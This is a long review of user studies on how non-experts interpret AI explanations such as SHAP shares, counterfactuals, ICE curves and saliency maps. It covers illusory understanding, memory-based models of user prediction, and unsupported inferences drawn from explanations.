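The explanations raised the crowd workers' average rating by 0.42, but it then fell by 1.11, ending 0.69 below where it was before they had seen any explanations. So most of the confidence they lost was confidence they had before seeing the explanations. This makes the study weaker evidence that SHAP explanations create an illusion of understanding. The results fit better with the view that people already overestimated what they could learn from a table of predictions, and that the explanations made them overestimate it a little more.

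### About one question better than guessing

Six of the eight test questions were forward simulations. Participants saw a loan request and chose one of five ranges for the model's prediction, from 0–20% up to 81–100%. The other two questions showed three requests and asked which had the highest or the lowest predicted risk. Someone who guessed every time would on average get

$$6\times\tfrac{1}{5}+2\times\tfrac{1}{3}\approx 1.87$$

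questions right. (Chromik and colleagues give 1.86.) The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the crowd workers 2.66. Both scores are significantly better than guessing, so people had learned something or had brought some useful assumptions with them. But the advantage over guessing is only about one question for the moderated group and 0.8 of a question for the crowd workers.

In a more demanding comparison, the average participant in either group did worse than a hypothetical person who can always tell whether a risk is high or low but knows nothing else about the model. The study reports that the model's predictions for the six forward simulations were 0%, 11%, 29%, 68%, 69% and 100%. This person would choose at random between the two lowest ranges for a low risk and between the two highest for a high one, getting three of the six right on average. Guessing on the other two questions would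 bring the average total to 3.67.

Counting only exact hits is a harsh way to score these questions, because 0–20% is a much better answer than 81–100% when the risk is 29%. The researchers therefore also counted how many ranges each answer was from the correct one. The moderated group missed by 1.07 ranges on average and the crowd workers by 1.22, a significant difference. Random guessing would give an average miss of 1.7. Always choosing the middle range would give an average miss of 1.5 and no exact hits, so part of the participants' advantage over random guessing could come from avoiding extreme answers.

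The crowd workers were less accurate by this measure but, on average, more confident in their answers. This is some of the study's better evidence of overconfidence because it compares confidence in particular answers with the accuracy of those answers, although only between groups.

The test is too short to show much about individuals. If everyone had guessed, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 1.2. The participants' scores had standard deviations of 1.05 and 1.20, so luck alone could have produced the spread. A participant with four right answers may have understood the model no better than one with two.

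### What made the ratings fall?

Chromik and colleagues conclude that participants overrated their understanding and that the procedure exposed this. They argue that the moderator's presence made people think hard and notice gaps as soon as they tried to write an explanation, while the crowd workers relied on quick impressions and noticed no gaps until they saw their scores.

The timings fit this account. The moderated group spent an average of 9.8 minutes exploring the shaded table, while the crowd workers spent 3.8 minutes, well under half of the time allowed. The moderated group also spent longer on the writing (10.9 minutes compared with 6.7) and on the test (7.1 compared with 3.3).

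Besides effort, the groups differed in age, country and pay. The crowd workers had also given a rating before they saw the explanations, which may have made them reluctant to change it much. A researcher watched the moderated participants, which may have made some of them more modest. Contact with a person can lower ratings even without a test. In *Information That Matters* (2024), lay participants asked questions about an algorithm and received answers, and several then rated their understanding lower than before. One said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it."

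Neither group had a control condition in which people rated their understanding again without trying to explain the model. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) included one for devices such as zippers and sewing machines. In its second experiment, 156 people explained how one device works and then rated their understanding of six devices again. Another 172 copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining a device.

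The copyists' average rating fell by 0.19, although they had explained nothing. In a third experiment with a wider range of topics, copying the same text lowered ratings by 0.15. The crowd workers' ratings fell by a similar amount, 0.14, after they wrote about the loan model, so whatever lowered the copyists' ratings could also account for this drop.

The moderated group's fall of 0.65 is several times as large, and larger than the falls Meyers and colleagues found among people who did explain something (0.21 to 0.54). The comparison is rough because the topics, participants and instructions all differed. Still, rating the same thing twice seems unlikely to account for a fall this large. The loan study itself supports this, since ratings did not drop when people gave them again after the test.

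The reason the moderated group's ratings fell is less clear. Participants in the second experiment lowered their ratings by 0.36 for the device they had explained and by 0.44 for the devices they had not, much as in the study by Wilson and Marsh. Trying to explain a loan model may likewise make people feel less knowledgeable in general. The moderated participants may have concluded that they were bad at explaining things rather than that they had misunderstood this model. Asking them to rate their understanding of an unrelated topic before and after would have helped to distinguish these two possibilities.

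A comparison topic would also have helped to interpret the fall in ratings. Rozenblit and Keil compared devices with capitals and film plots, and Cadario and colleagues compared an algorithm with a doctor, but the loan study had only one model and one kind of explanation. If ratings had fallen just as far for a simple points table that participants could in fact predict, the fall would reveal little about SHAP or random forests.

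### Believing the score

Among the crowd workers, nearly nine-tenths of the fall came after they read how many of the eight requests they had predicted "like the AI", which was fewer than three on average. Most people who get a third of the answers right on a test will feel they did badly, whatever they thought beforehand and whatever the test measures.

One reply is that participants should have adjusted their ratings after seeing their scores, because the scores gave them new information about how well they understood the model. People who got fewer questions right did lower their ratings more. Chromik and colleagues also point out that crowd workers lowered their ratings even with five right answers, while moderated participants with four did not, which suggests that the crowd workers had expected to do better. Expecting a higher score than one gets is a kind of overconfidence.

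This reply has some force, but participants could learn little from their scores. The spread of the scores indicates that they depended heavily on luck, and participants had no obvious way of knowing that a guesser would get fewer than two answers right. A crowd worker who got three right had done better than chance on a hard test but may have thought they had failed an easy one. The study would be more convincing if participants had estimated their scores before seeing them. The difference between estimated and actual scores would then have measured their overconfidence directly, in the same units.

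The 2002 experiments asked students at the end to rate their original and their present understanding separately, to guard against the effect of discouragement. The loan study asked for only one rating at the end. By then participants had seen the correct answer and the SHAP explanation for eight more requests, so they knew more about the model than at any earlier stage, yet their ratings were at their lowest. With only one rating, it is unclear whether they were judging what they had known before the results, had raised their standards, or simply felt deflated.

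At the end, 85% of the moderated group and 69% of the crowd workers agreed that the procedure had helped them to assess their own understanding. These answers are some evidence that it did, but they are also self-reports, and the point of the study is that self-reports of understanding are unreliable.

### A scale and a test that do not meet

The study does not show how far people overrated themselves, because the rating scale and the test have no common unit. An average rating of 4.75 means that the typical crowd worker claimed to know a little more than the relative importance of the features, which does not imply any particular number of right answers. Someone could know that credit history matters more than marital status and still be unable to say whether a given borrower's risk is 29% or 41%.

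The two questions that asked participants to compare three requests look closer to level 4. However, the requests differed in features that had only medium to low effects on average, so knowing which features mattered most would have helped participants little.

People can also change their standard during the session, even with anchored levels. In *Better Together?* (2024), participants with no technical knowledge of AI studied explanations of an algorithm that estimates job-seekers' chances of finding work. Most gave their understanding the same rating afterwards as before, while saying aloud that it had improved. One explained that their understanding was still "good" but now much better informed. Participants seemed to judge themselves against the information they had at the time. The definitions in the loan study should have limited this, but a person's idea of what it takes to know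 all "possible interactions" may well change after seeing eight predictions explained.

A bigger gap in the design is that nobody took the test before seeing the explanations. The crowd workers rated their own understanding after the plain table and again after the explanations, but those ratings can't show how much the explanations taught them. If they would have scored 1.9 after the table alone, the explanations taught them nearly everything they knew. If they would have scored 2.7, the explanations taught them nothing and only made them feel better informed, and if they would have scored 3, the explanations did harm.

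Other research fills this gap only tentatively. The survey of user studies by Rong and colleagues found that explanations tend to raise perceived understanding but have mixed effects on demonstrated understanding. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), which did include a group without explanations, reports that Shapley explanations improved understanding significantly over having none, but that people overrated how well they could generalise from them. If the loan table worked in the same way, its users gained some real knowledge but overestimated how widely it applied.

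### The study's reputation and what came after

Chromik and colleagues name two limitations. They studied one simplified decision with tabular data, so the results may not carry over to other decisions, or to images and text. Their participants were educated lay people, and physicians or risk managers may reason quite differently. The researchers suggest varying the scenario, the model's complexity and the type of explanation. They do not discuss the lack of a control group or a first test.

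They also doubt that people will ever be able to predict complex non-linear models correctly. If they are right, a score of 2.85 out of 8 counts less against this particular table. The criticism then has to be that people felt they understood the model, rather than that they failed to understand it.

In his doctoral thesis from the same year, *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, Chromik (2021) writes that illusory understanding "can emerge" when non-experts use explanations. The evidence supports this modest claim. Later citations are often less careful. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper on people who turn to chatbots for advice, cites the loan study as showing that users feel they understand a model after seeing its explanations but predict its decisions poorly. Both points are true, but the paper omits that the participants beat chance and that the crowd workers had felt almost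 as confident without explanations.

Nobody appears to have repeated the five-stage design in the five years since, with or without the missing controls, so the result still rests on 147 participants and one small model, even though people cite it often.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later experiment, which instead tested the effect of making explanations less correct. In it, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify artificial time series, using highlighted regions as explanations. Because the researchers had invented both the data and the AI's rule, they could set the share of highlighting that fell in the right place at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 cases with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

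Participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated to some extent with their accuracy when the highlighting was completely correct, but not when it was somewhat faulty. This comparison helps address whether the people who feel they understand a model best can also predict it, which averages like those in the loan study leave open. But the analysis was exploratory, and participants rated themselves only once, at the end, so it can't show whether ratings fall after a test. Users outside the laboratory usually can't check whether an explanation is faulty, so their sense of understanding may not be a reliable guide to how well they can predict the model.

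The experiment also suggests that a good prediction score, like a confident self-rating, can overstate how well someone understands the AI. Some participants accurately predicted the AI but then described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked them what it was using.

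## How do lay users build a picture of the model from single cases?

Six of the 40 moderated participants in the loan study thought aloud while they explored the shaded table. Chromik and colleagues kept this group small because talking takes mental effort and can change how people perform on a demanding task. The researchers later reviewed the screen and audio recordings for recurring themes. Six people are too few to show how common any habit is, but the recordings show how these six used the table before they rated themselves and took the test.

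### From colours to rules of thumb

Participants first scanned the red and blue cells for anything that looked out of place, and one hovered over several cells to learn what the shades meant. Another went through the table column by column, looking for "global heuristics that always apply". A third sorted the rows and loaded one set of requests after another in search of visual patterns. He soon concluded that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other features, but a few sets later he found a request that contradicted this.

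Odd cells like that one guided most participants' reasoning. One person saw an unusually strong effect for a single borrower and realised that features must interact. Participants often investigated an oddity by copying the borrower into the what-if row and changing one value at a time. They also compared pairs of borrowers to try to work out what made the difference.

These methods are sensible but can easily miss an interaction. Changing one value shows its effect for that borrower only, so editing the sister's credit item in the toy loan model would not show that the same edit does nothing for her brother. Comparing two borrowers has a different weakness, because they usually differ in several features at once.

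All six participants realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some also assumed that a feature's effect always runs in one direction, for example that risk changes steadily with the number of dependents. When they found cases that contradicted this, they judged the AI's behaviour "illogical".

When an effect clashed with what participants already believed, they looked for a short phrase to remember it by, such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk. That does not make sense." These phrases covered only a few features and missed others that mattered, including the borrower's gender. When participants later had to write down how the model worked, some pieced their account together from these phrases and the colours they remembered.

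Some participants said it was hard to know when to generalise from an outlier. Chromik and colleagues concluded that people understood the reasons for individual predictions but struggled to judge how typical those reasons were. The table was little help with this, because a SHAP share doesn't show how many other borrowers would get a similar one.

### Twenty students and three displays

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied these habits more systematically. They interviewed 20 undergraduates from various subjects, turned the students' strategies into a computer simulation of a user, and compared the simulation with the answers of 335 other people.

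The students saw cases with five features, such as a wine's alcohol content and acidity, and predicted which of two labels an AI would give. The labels were called "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that students could not rely on their ideas about good wine. Each student worked with two of three versions and thought aloud throughout. On each trial, they predicted the label from the features alone, predicted again with an explanation if their version had one, and then saw the AI's answer.

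In the version without explanations, students picked out a few features that seemed to matter in general and ignored the others, often on little evidence. One student dismissed acidity after recalling a single low-quality wine with a low pH.

Another version showed importance scores as bars. The bars showed how strongly each feature supported the AI's answer, but not which answer that was. Some students looked at the features with the longest bars and tried to remember earlier wines with similar values. Others worked out from experience which label each feature pointed to, then added up the bars on each side. A few ignored the wine's values and looked for patterns in the bars alone. One of them chose Type 1 whenever the bar for vinegar taint was longer than the bar for alcohol. This strategy is flawed because a feature can be equally important for opposite reasons in two different wines.

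The remaining version showed signed attributions as bars pointing towards one label or the other. With these, every student added up the bars in some way. Many looked only at the longest ones unless the result was close, and one just counted the blue bars.

Students who had to predict without the bars tried to remember them or fill them in. Some also gave up on the explanations while these were still on the screen. One relied heavily on the importance scores at first but stopped because the predictions were "sometimes" still wrong.

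### A simulated memory

CoAX, the simulation, treats prediction as a matter of remembering similar cases. This idea comes from instance-based learning, a psychological theory of how people make decisions from experience. The weight of a remembered case *x*′ in a judgment about a new case *x* is

$$S(x,x')=e^{-\alpha d(x,x')+A},\qquad A=-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln \Delta t$$

Here *d* is the distance between the two cases' feature values, and α sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. *A* is the activation of the memory, which fades with the time Δ*t* since the person saw the case. Together, the two formulas give a weight of *e*^(−α*d*) divided by the square root of the elapsed time. A case whose activation falls below a retrieval threshold ρ is left out.

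The probability of predicting a label *y* is that label's share of the total weight:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{x'\ \text{labelled}\ y}S(x,x')}{\sum_{x'}S(x,x')}$$

Suppose that α is 10 and ρ is −2, and that we measure time in seconds. The person then forgets any case after about 55 seconds, when its activation reaches −2. Someone looking at a new wine has already seen three others (the figures are invented):

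| Earlier wine | AI's label | Distance from new wine | Seconds ago | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Type 2 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.61 ÷ 4 = 0.15 |
| B | Type 1 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.22 ÷ 2 = 0.11 |
| C | Type 1 | 0 | 100 | forgotten |

The person answers "Type 2" with a probability of 0.15 out of 0.26, or about 58%. Wine C was identical to the new wine and was labeled Type 1, but the person has forgotten it. If they had remembered it, its weight of 0.10 would have lowered the probability to 42%. So someone can study and understand the right example and still get the answer wrong a minute and a half later.

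Each strategy from the interviews is a variation on this process. To simulate people who ignore most features, CoAX measures distance using only the few features that best separate the two labels among the remembered cases. To simulate people who follow the longest bars, it uses the features with the highest importance scores in each case.

For people who add up the bars, CoAX uses a different formula:

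$$P(\text{Type 1})=\sigma\Bigl(\zeta\sum_r a_r\,y_r\Bigr)$$

Here *a*ᵣ is the importance score of feature *r*, and *y*ᵣ is +1 if the person thinks the feature points to Type 1 and −1 if they think it points to Type 2. The function σ turns the total into a probability, and ζ sets how strongly the person responds to the total. Suppose alcohol has a score of 3 and points to Type 1, while acidity and sulphates have scores of 2 each and point to Type 2. The total is −1, so the person leans towards Type 2. If they misremember the direction of either acidity or sulphates, the total becomes +3 and they lean towards Type 1. Signed bars remove this source of error because they show the direction.

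### What happened when the bars disappeared

The larger study had 335 crowd workers. Each saw one of the three versions and one of three data sets, in which an AI classified people's incomes, forest types or wines. They practised on 20 cases with feedback, in two sessions, and took 72 test trials without feedback. Those who had practised with explanations also had them for half of the test trials. The table gives the percentage of participants' predictions that matched the AI's answer. Guessing would match 50%.

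| Practice | Test | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed attributions | Bars visible | 86 | 95 | 84 |
| Importance scores | Bars visible | 80 | 62 | 65 |
| Signed attributions | Bars hidden | 80 | 57 | 67 |
| Importance scores | Bars hidden | 74 | 59 | 69 |
| No explanations | No bars | 68 | 58 | 61 |

In the forest data set, people who could see the signed attributions as bars predicted the AI's output almost perfectly. The attributions were SHAP values, so participants could get the answer just by adding them up. Without the bars, they did no better than people who had never seen an explanation, so practising with the bars seems to have taught them almost nothing they could use without them.

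Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared people who had practised with an explanation and then worked without it with people who never had one. Of the six comparisons (two kinds of explanation in three data sets), only one was statistically significant, for importance scores with wine. This is much weaker support than their summary suggests, which says that people who had practised with either kind of explanation did significantly better. Five of the six differences did favour the people who had practised with explanations, and those for income and wine were between 5 and 11 points, so there may be a real benefit that the study was too small to confirm.

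These figures probably overstate how well lay users do in general. The researchers excluded another 165 people who failed a comprehension check on the display, so everyone counted in the table could at least read the bars.

### Which strategies fit, and which worked

Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted each strategy to a person's answers and kept the one that matched best, because they could not ask people about their reasoning on every trial. When signed attributions were visible, adding up the bars was the best match for everyone except those who seemed to answer at random. When the attributions were hidden, only 32% to 65% of people, depending on the data set, still seemed to add up remembered shares. The others had gone back to relying on a few favourite features.

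People shown importance scores again used a mix of strategies. Between 37% and 39% added up the scores, 18% to 37% looked for earlier cases that resembled the new one on the features with the longest bars, and 3% to 7% used patterns in the bars alone. Another 22% to 35% seemed to ignore the explanation. Across the whole study, random answering best matched the answers of about 14% of participants.

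The simulation fitted people's answers moderately well. Its published likelihoods convert to a typical probability of about 73% for the answer a person chose with signed attributions, 68% with importance scores and 63% without explanations. The researchers also tried three ordinary machine learning models as substitutes for users, and the best reached about 65%, 55% and 56% in the same three conditions.

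However, CoAX has more adjustable parts than those models, and a more flexible model can fit answers better without being closer to the truth. On the Bayesian information criterion, a standard correction for this, CoAX still scores slightly better for people with importance scores or no explanations. For people with signed attributions, two of the ordinary models score better (21.3 and 22.3 against 25.7 for CoAX, where lower is better). It is still very plausible that people add up signed bars, since every student in the interviews did so, but the fit to the larger study adds little evidence for it.

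Among people who could see importance scores, those who seemed to add them up were significantly more accurate than those who seemed to ignore them, in all three data sets. When the explanations were hidden, no strategy was significantly better than another. The ranking of strategies is partly circular, because the researchers inferred each person's strategy from the same answers they scored for accuracy. Correctly adding up the scores usually gives the AI's answer, so anyone who did well was likely to be classed as adding them up.

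### When people get the whole explanation

In the CoAX study, people had to work out the AI's general behaviour from single cases. In *Rules or Weights?*, the same team (Bin Rawshan and colleagues) removed this step by giving participants a global explanation that stayed the same for every case. It was either a small decision tree (a flowchart of thresholds) or a list of weights to multiply by the feature values and add up. These simplified copies of the AI gave the same answer as the AI in 90% of the cases.

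In interviews with 24 students, those given the tree followed its branches from the top. Those given the weights either did approximate arithmetic or avoided it by remembering whether each feature counted for or against a label and roughly how much. One student tried to remember the actual weights but could recall only that the first was "minus 500".

The researchers then tested 340 crowd workers on wines and mushrooms, after excluding 300 others who failed a comprehension check. Participants predicted the AI's answer correctly 79% of the time for mushrooms and 75% for wine when they could see the tree, and 64% for both when they had to remember it. Those given a list of weights did about as well from memory as with the list in view. For wine, they scored 72% from memory, significantly better than people who had to remember the tree. For mushrooms, participants who could see their explanation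 did better with the tree than with the weights (79% against 66%), perhaps because the features of mushrooms relate less linearly to the AI's answer.

The simulation in this study, called CoXAM, offers a reason why trees are harder to remember. It stores separate facts instead of whole cases, and a fact is easier to recall if the person has used it often and recently. Leaving out random noise and mismatched cues, a fact's activation is

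$$A=\ln\sum_j \frac{1}{\sqrt{\Delta t_j}}$$

where Δ*t*ⱼ is the time since the *j*-th use. A threshold that someone used 4 and 16 seconds ago has an activation of ln(0.5 + 0.25), or about −0.3. One that they used only once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of −2.3 and is much easier to lose.

To follow a tree from memory, a person must recall the feature, the threshold and where the branch leads at each branching point, and then the label at the end. A path with two branching points therefore takes seven recalls. If each succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the person would complete the path less than half the time. By contrast, someone who forgets one weight out of six can still use the other five.

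CoXAM also assumes that people weigh accuracy against effort. It gives each strategy a value

$$V=U-\gamma T$$

where *U* is the probability of a correct answer, *T* is the time needed and γ is the cost of a second to that person. For wine with the explanation visible, simulated users were right 75.5% of the time in 11.2 seconds when they judged the weights by feel, and 72.1% of the time in 8.7 seconds when they followed the tree. By this formula, anyone who would give up more than about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy to save a second should choose the tree. Someone can therefore settle for a worse method without misunderstanding anything.

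Participants did much worse in the counterfactual task, where they had to change a case so that the AI would give the other label. For wine, the success rate was 44% with weights and 27% with the tree. Some of the students in the interviews had repeated a change from an earlier case. According to the fitted simulation, crowd workers with the tree did this in an estimated 43% of trials, and it worked only 21% to 33% of the time. The simulation reproduced people's average scores less closely in this task than in forward simulation (a typical error of 5.5 points compared with 1.8).

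### Expecting the AI to think as you do

Both simulations start with users who know nothing about the AI and learn from what they see. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) instead assumes that people expect an AI to make the same judgments as they would. In this theory, they interpret an explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given.

The theory concerns saliency maps, which are heatmaps that mark the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's answer. Suppose an AI labels an image of a cat on a laptop as either "cat" or "laptop". Before seeing a heatmap, most people would expect the AI to answer "cat". If the heatmap then highlights the keyboard, they change their minds, because they themselves would highlight the keyboard only to justify "laptop".

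Yang and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence:

$$P(c\mid e,x)=\frac{p(e\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x)}{\sum_{c'}p(e\mid c',x)\,P(c'\mid x)}$$

*P*(*c*|*x*) is the person's expectation that the AI will give image *x* the label *c*, before any explanation. *p*(*e*|*c*,*x*) measures how well the heatmap *e* fits that label:

$$p(e\mid c,x)=\lambda e^{-\lambda(1-\text{sim})}$$

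Here "sim" is the similarity between the AI's heatmap and the one people would draw for that label, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. λ sets how quickly the fit worsens as the two maps diverge, and is the only number the researchers fitted to people's answers.

In the cat example, suppose people initially give "cat" a 73% chance and λ is 3. Suppose also that the heatmap has a similarity of 0.2 to their own map for "cat" and 0.8 to their map for "laptop". The heatmap then fits "cat" only about a sixth as well as "laptop", and the chance they give "cat" falls to 31%.

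To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs that an image classifier had labelled, 59 of them wrongly. A group of 41 people chose which of two labels the classifier had given each photograph, and another 46 did the same with heatmaps. Separate groups marked the regions they thought mattered for each label.

Without heatmaps, people expected the AI to give the correct label 73% of the time, although it had done so for only 34% of the photographs. Heatmaps improved people's predictions by 14 percentage points when the AI had made a mistake and worsened them by about 3 points when it had not. Their predictions became less accurate on 33 of the 89 images. The theory's predictions followed these differences closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across images, but much of that correlation must come from people's starting expectations, which the researchers measured rather than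 predicted.

The 73% has another possible explanation. The correct label was usually also the one participants would have chosen, so they may have expected the AI to be accurate, whatever they thought of the image. Decisions without a correct answer can separate these possibilities. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make economic choices involving risk, waiting and generosity, and then to predict what GPT-4o, a language model, would choose for a user. Participants earned a bonus for accurate predictions.

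In every problem, the average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to the AI's. People also tended to predict whatever they had chosen themselves, so people with different preferences expected different choices from the same AI. A general belief that AI is accurate can't explain this. The tendency was about as strong as when participants predicted other people's choices, and He and colleagues found no sign that experience with generative AI reduced it.

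People may also generalise from an AI's answers as they would from a person's. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) describes a survey in which people saw an answer to one question and judged how the same respondent would do on another. They weren't told whether the respondent was a person or a language model. Their judgments became more accurate as their confidence rose when the respondent was human, but this connection was less clear when it was a language model. Neither of these studies involved feature attributions, but a borrower could make the same assumption about a lender's model.

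### Different errors about the same applicant

In all these accounts, people predict what the AI will do in an unseen case from something they already have in mind, such as an earlier case, a remembered share or their own opinion, and they usually consider only a few features. They don't work out the AI's full pattern of behaviour in any of the accounts, so they should make mistakes when features interact, but the mistakes should differ from one account to another.

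The brother in the toy loan model has a bad credit item and a rural home, and his correct risk figure is 40%. His sister has the credit item and a risk of 60%, and his rural neighbour has clean credit and a risk of 40%. He might estimate his own risk in different ways. If he adds the shares he remembers from their explanations, he gets 60%. If he thinks of similar cases instead, each shares one of his two features, so his estimate falls between 40% and 60%, closer to whichever case he saw last. If he asks what he would do as a lender, he may decide that two drawbacks are worse than one and go above 60%.

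An experiment could tell these errors apart by changing the order of the examples and, separately, replacing the feature names with meaningless letters. The order should matter most to people who rely on remembered cases. The letters should matter most to people who rely on their own opinions, and should hardly affect anyone who adds up bars. None of these studies made such a comparison, and each used material that suited its own account. Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose topics and neutral labels that kept prior beliefs out, while Yang and colleagues chose everyday objects that almost everyone has a definite opinion about.

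Baer and colleagues' experiment with artificial time series shows that people struggle even when they have no opinions to project. The highlighting marked where to look but not what to look for, which was either a peak or a valley. With completely correct highlighting, participants correctly predicted the AI's output 69% of the time on average, but some did very well while others stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. When asked what the AI was using, some participants described only the highlighting, much like the students who looked for patterns in the importance bars. Others predicted well but named the wrong pattern, possibly because they matched new curves to similar ones they remembered without forming a rule.

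Lending falls between wine and everyday objects in familiarity, since most people have some idea of who is a risky borrower but no experience of approving or rejecting loans. The think-aloud participants seem to have relied on both memory and opinion. They remembered striking cases, which often stood out because they went against what the participants thought a sensible lender would do.

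## What do users read into a local explanation that it does not say?

People can misjudge a model because they forget an example or project their own opinions onto it. They can also make an out-of-scope inference, which means drawing a conclusion that the explanation doesn't support, even while the explanation is in front of them. The brother in the toy loan model did this when he treated his sister's +15 as the fixed value of a credit item.

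Ordinary test questions can miss when users read too much into an explanation, because users may reach the right answer through an inference the explanation doesn't support. A more direct test is to ask a question that can't be answered from the explanation and see whether users notice.

### Two hundred people and a "cannot infer" option

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) gave this kind of test to 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. The models classified people as having a high or low risk of a chronic disease, based on measurements such as glucose level and body mass index. About half of the participants saw explanations of a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The others saw explanations of a small decision tree.

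Everyone worked with four explanations in random order:

- **Feature importance:** a bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature overall.
- **Decision surface:** a two-dimensional map of how one person's prediction would change if two features varied.
- **Counterfactual:** a sentence giving the smallest change that would have reversed one person's result.
- **Model architecture:** the model itself, as a tree diagram or an equation with a table of weights.

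Each explanation came with two statements, which participants marked as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, in one counterfactual, a high-risk person would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29. Participants could reject the statement that a BMI of 29 alone would have been enough, because the counterfactual gave the smallest sufficient change. They could not infer whether glucose and BMI were the most influential of the seven features for this person.

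Both models were simple enough for the explanations to describe them exactly, so inaccurate explanations can't account for the wrong answers.

| Explanation | Correct on the answerable statement | Correct on the unanswerable statement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

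The figures marked "about" are estimates from the study's regression coefficients. Random guessing among the three options would give a third of the answers right, so people did worse than chance on the unanswerable statements with three of the four explanations. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but people chose it fewer than two times on average. The estimates imply that they chose it for about 28% of the unanswerable statements and 19% of the answerable ones, so they were only slightly more likely to choose it when it was right than when it was wrong.

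Feature importance was a global explanation in this study. For the logistic regression, the bars showed the size of each weight without its sign, so a feature that lowers the risk could have the same bar as one that raises it. Yet about four in five people gave a definite answer when asked whether raising two of the features would raise the predicted risk. They treated a general description of the model as if it showed how a change would affect someone's result. The brother made the opposite mistake when he turned an explanation of one case into a rule for everybody.

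The low scores probably reflect some sensible background knowledge as well as misreadings, so some of these errors may be less serious than they look. Many people know that a higher BMI goes with a higher risk of diabetes. Participants who marked such a statement as true may have been right about the model and wrong only in thinking that the explanation showed it. The instructions asked them to judge from the explanation, but prior knowledge is hard to set aside.

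### Confidence in the wrong answers

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 72 for answerable statements and 67 for unanswerable ones, a small drop given that accuracy fell from 64% to about 28%.

On the answerable statements, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. On the unanswerable ones, people who wrongly chose "true" or "false" were more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer". This reversal was statistically significant for only two of the four explanations, feature importance and model architecture.

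Xuan and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. However, people may also choose "cannot infer" when they don't know, and they would then report low confidence. The less confident participants chose it only slightly more often than average (1.95 times compared with 1.875), which is some evidence against this explanation. But this compares different people, so it doesn't rule out that each person chose the option for the statements they felt least sure about.

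The paper's title refers to its broader claim that the explanations people understand best are also the most misleading. The evidence is thin because it comes from only four explanations, each with its own unanswerable statements. Model architecture also fits the pattern poorly, because people understood it least but did nearly as badly on its unanswerable statements as on those for the decision surface. Participants who did well on the answerable statements scored about the same as everyone else on the unanswerable ones. A safer conclusion is that understanding what an explanation shows does little to stop people from reading too much into it.

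### Nine people and three explanations of one score

These scores don't show how people arrived at their answers. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) began with interviews of nine people who had no training in machine learning and had applied for a credit card before. In the interview scenario, an AI gave an applicant called Alex a score of 31 for the likelihood of getting a higher card limit.

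The interviewees saw SHAP shares, a counterfactual explanation and ICE curves for Alex, one at a time. For each explanation, they answered the same four questions, using only what was in front of them, and described their reasoning. No explanation was enough to answer all four. The table shows how many of the nine interviewees relied on an assumption that the explanation did not support.

| Question | SHAP shares | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
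|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features affected the score most? | Answerable | 7 | 9 |
| Did this feature's current value raise or lower the score? | Answerable | 4 | 6 |
| Would increasing this feature raise or lower the score? | 4 | 1 | Answerable |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 | Answerable | Answerable |

When the explanation did contain the answer, the interviewees generally read it correctly.

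Four people who saw the SHAP shares treated a feature's contribution as a guide to what changing the feature would do. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and "we need to increase them". But a value can also count against an applicant because it is too high. For example, having nine open loans might get a negative share, and opening a tenth would be unlikely to help.

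From the counterfactual, seven people assumed that the features in the smallest change were the most important. Suppose that missed payments lower an applicant's score by 30 points, a high card balance lowers it by 5, and the applicant is 4 points short of approval. Paying off the balance may then be the smallest change that would win approval. The counterfactual would include only the balance, although the missed payments lowered the score far more.

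Four people also used the counterfactual to infer how a feature's current value had affected the score. One argued that if a feature needed to increase, it must have contributed negatively before. This inference can be wrong. The brother's rural home lowered his estimated risk, with a SHAP share of −5. But he can get his loan only by clearing the credit item and moving to town, which wrongly suggests that the home counted against him.

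With the ICE curves, all nine people judged a feature's importance by the size or shape of its curve. One thought the on-time payment rate had mattered most to Alex's score because it had "the steepest curve". A steep curve means that changing the feature would change the score a lot, but the feature may have contributed little to the current score. In a linear model with independent features, the payment rate gets a SHAP share of zero for an applicant whose rate is exactly average, however steep the line.

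All nine also assumed that the trends in Alex's curves would apply to other applicants. This is true of additive models, but not of the toy loan model, where the brother and sister have different curves for the credit item.

The table probably understates the problem, because it counts the question about reaching a score of 50 as answerable from the ICE curves. The curves can answer it if changing one feature is enough, but all nine interviewees assumed they could add the effects of several changes, which isn't safe when features interact. According to the brother's curves, clearing his credit item alone would leave his risk at 40%, and moving to town alone would raise it by 20 points. Adding these effects gives a risk of 60%, but making both changes would lower it to 20%.

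An unsupported conclusion can still be true. In an additive model with independent features, a feature's SHAP share equals the height of its ICE curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height over all applicants. The six people who judged a feature's effect from Alex's position on the curve were therefore using a rule of thumb that may often work. The interviews tested whether the explanation supported their reasoning but did not measure how often their conclusions were true of the model.

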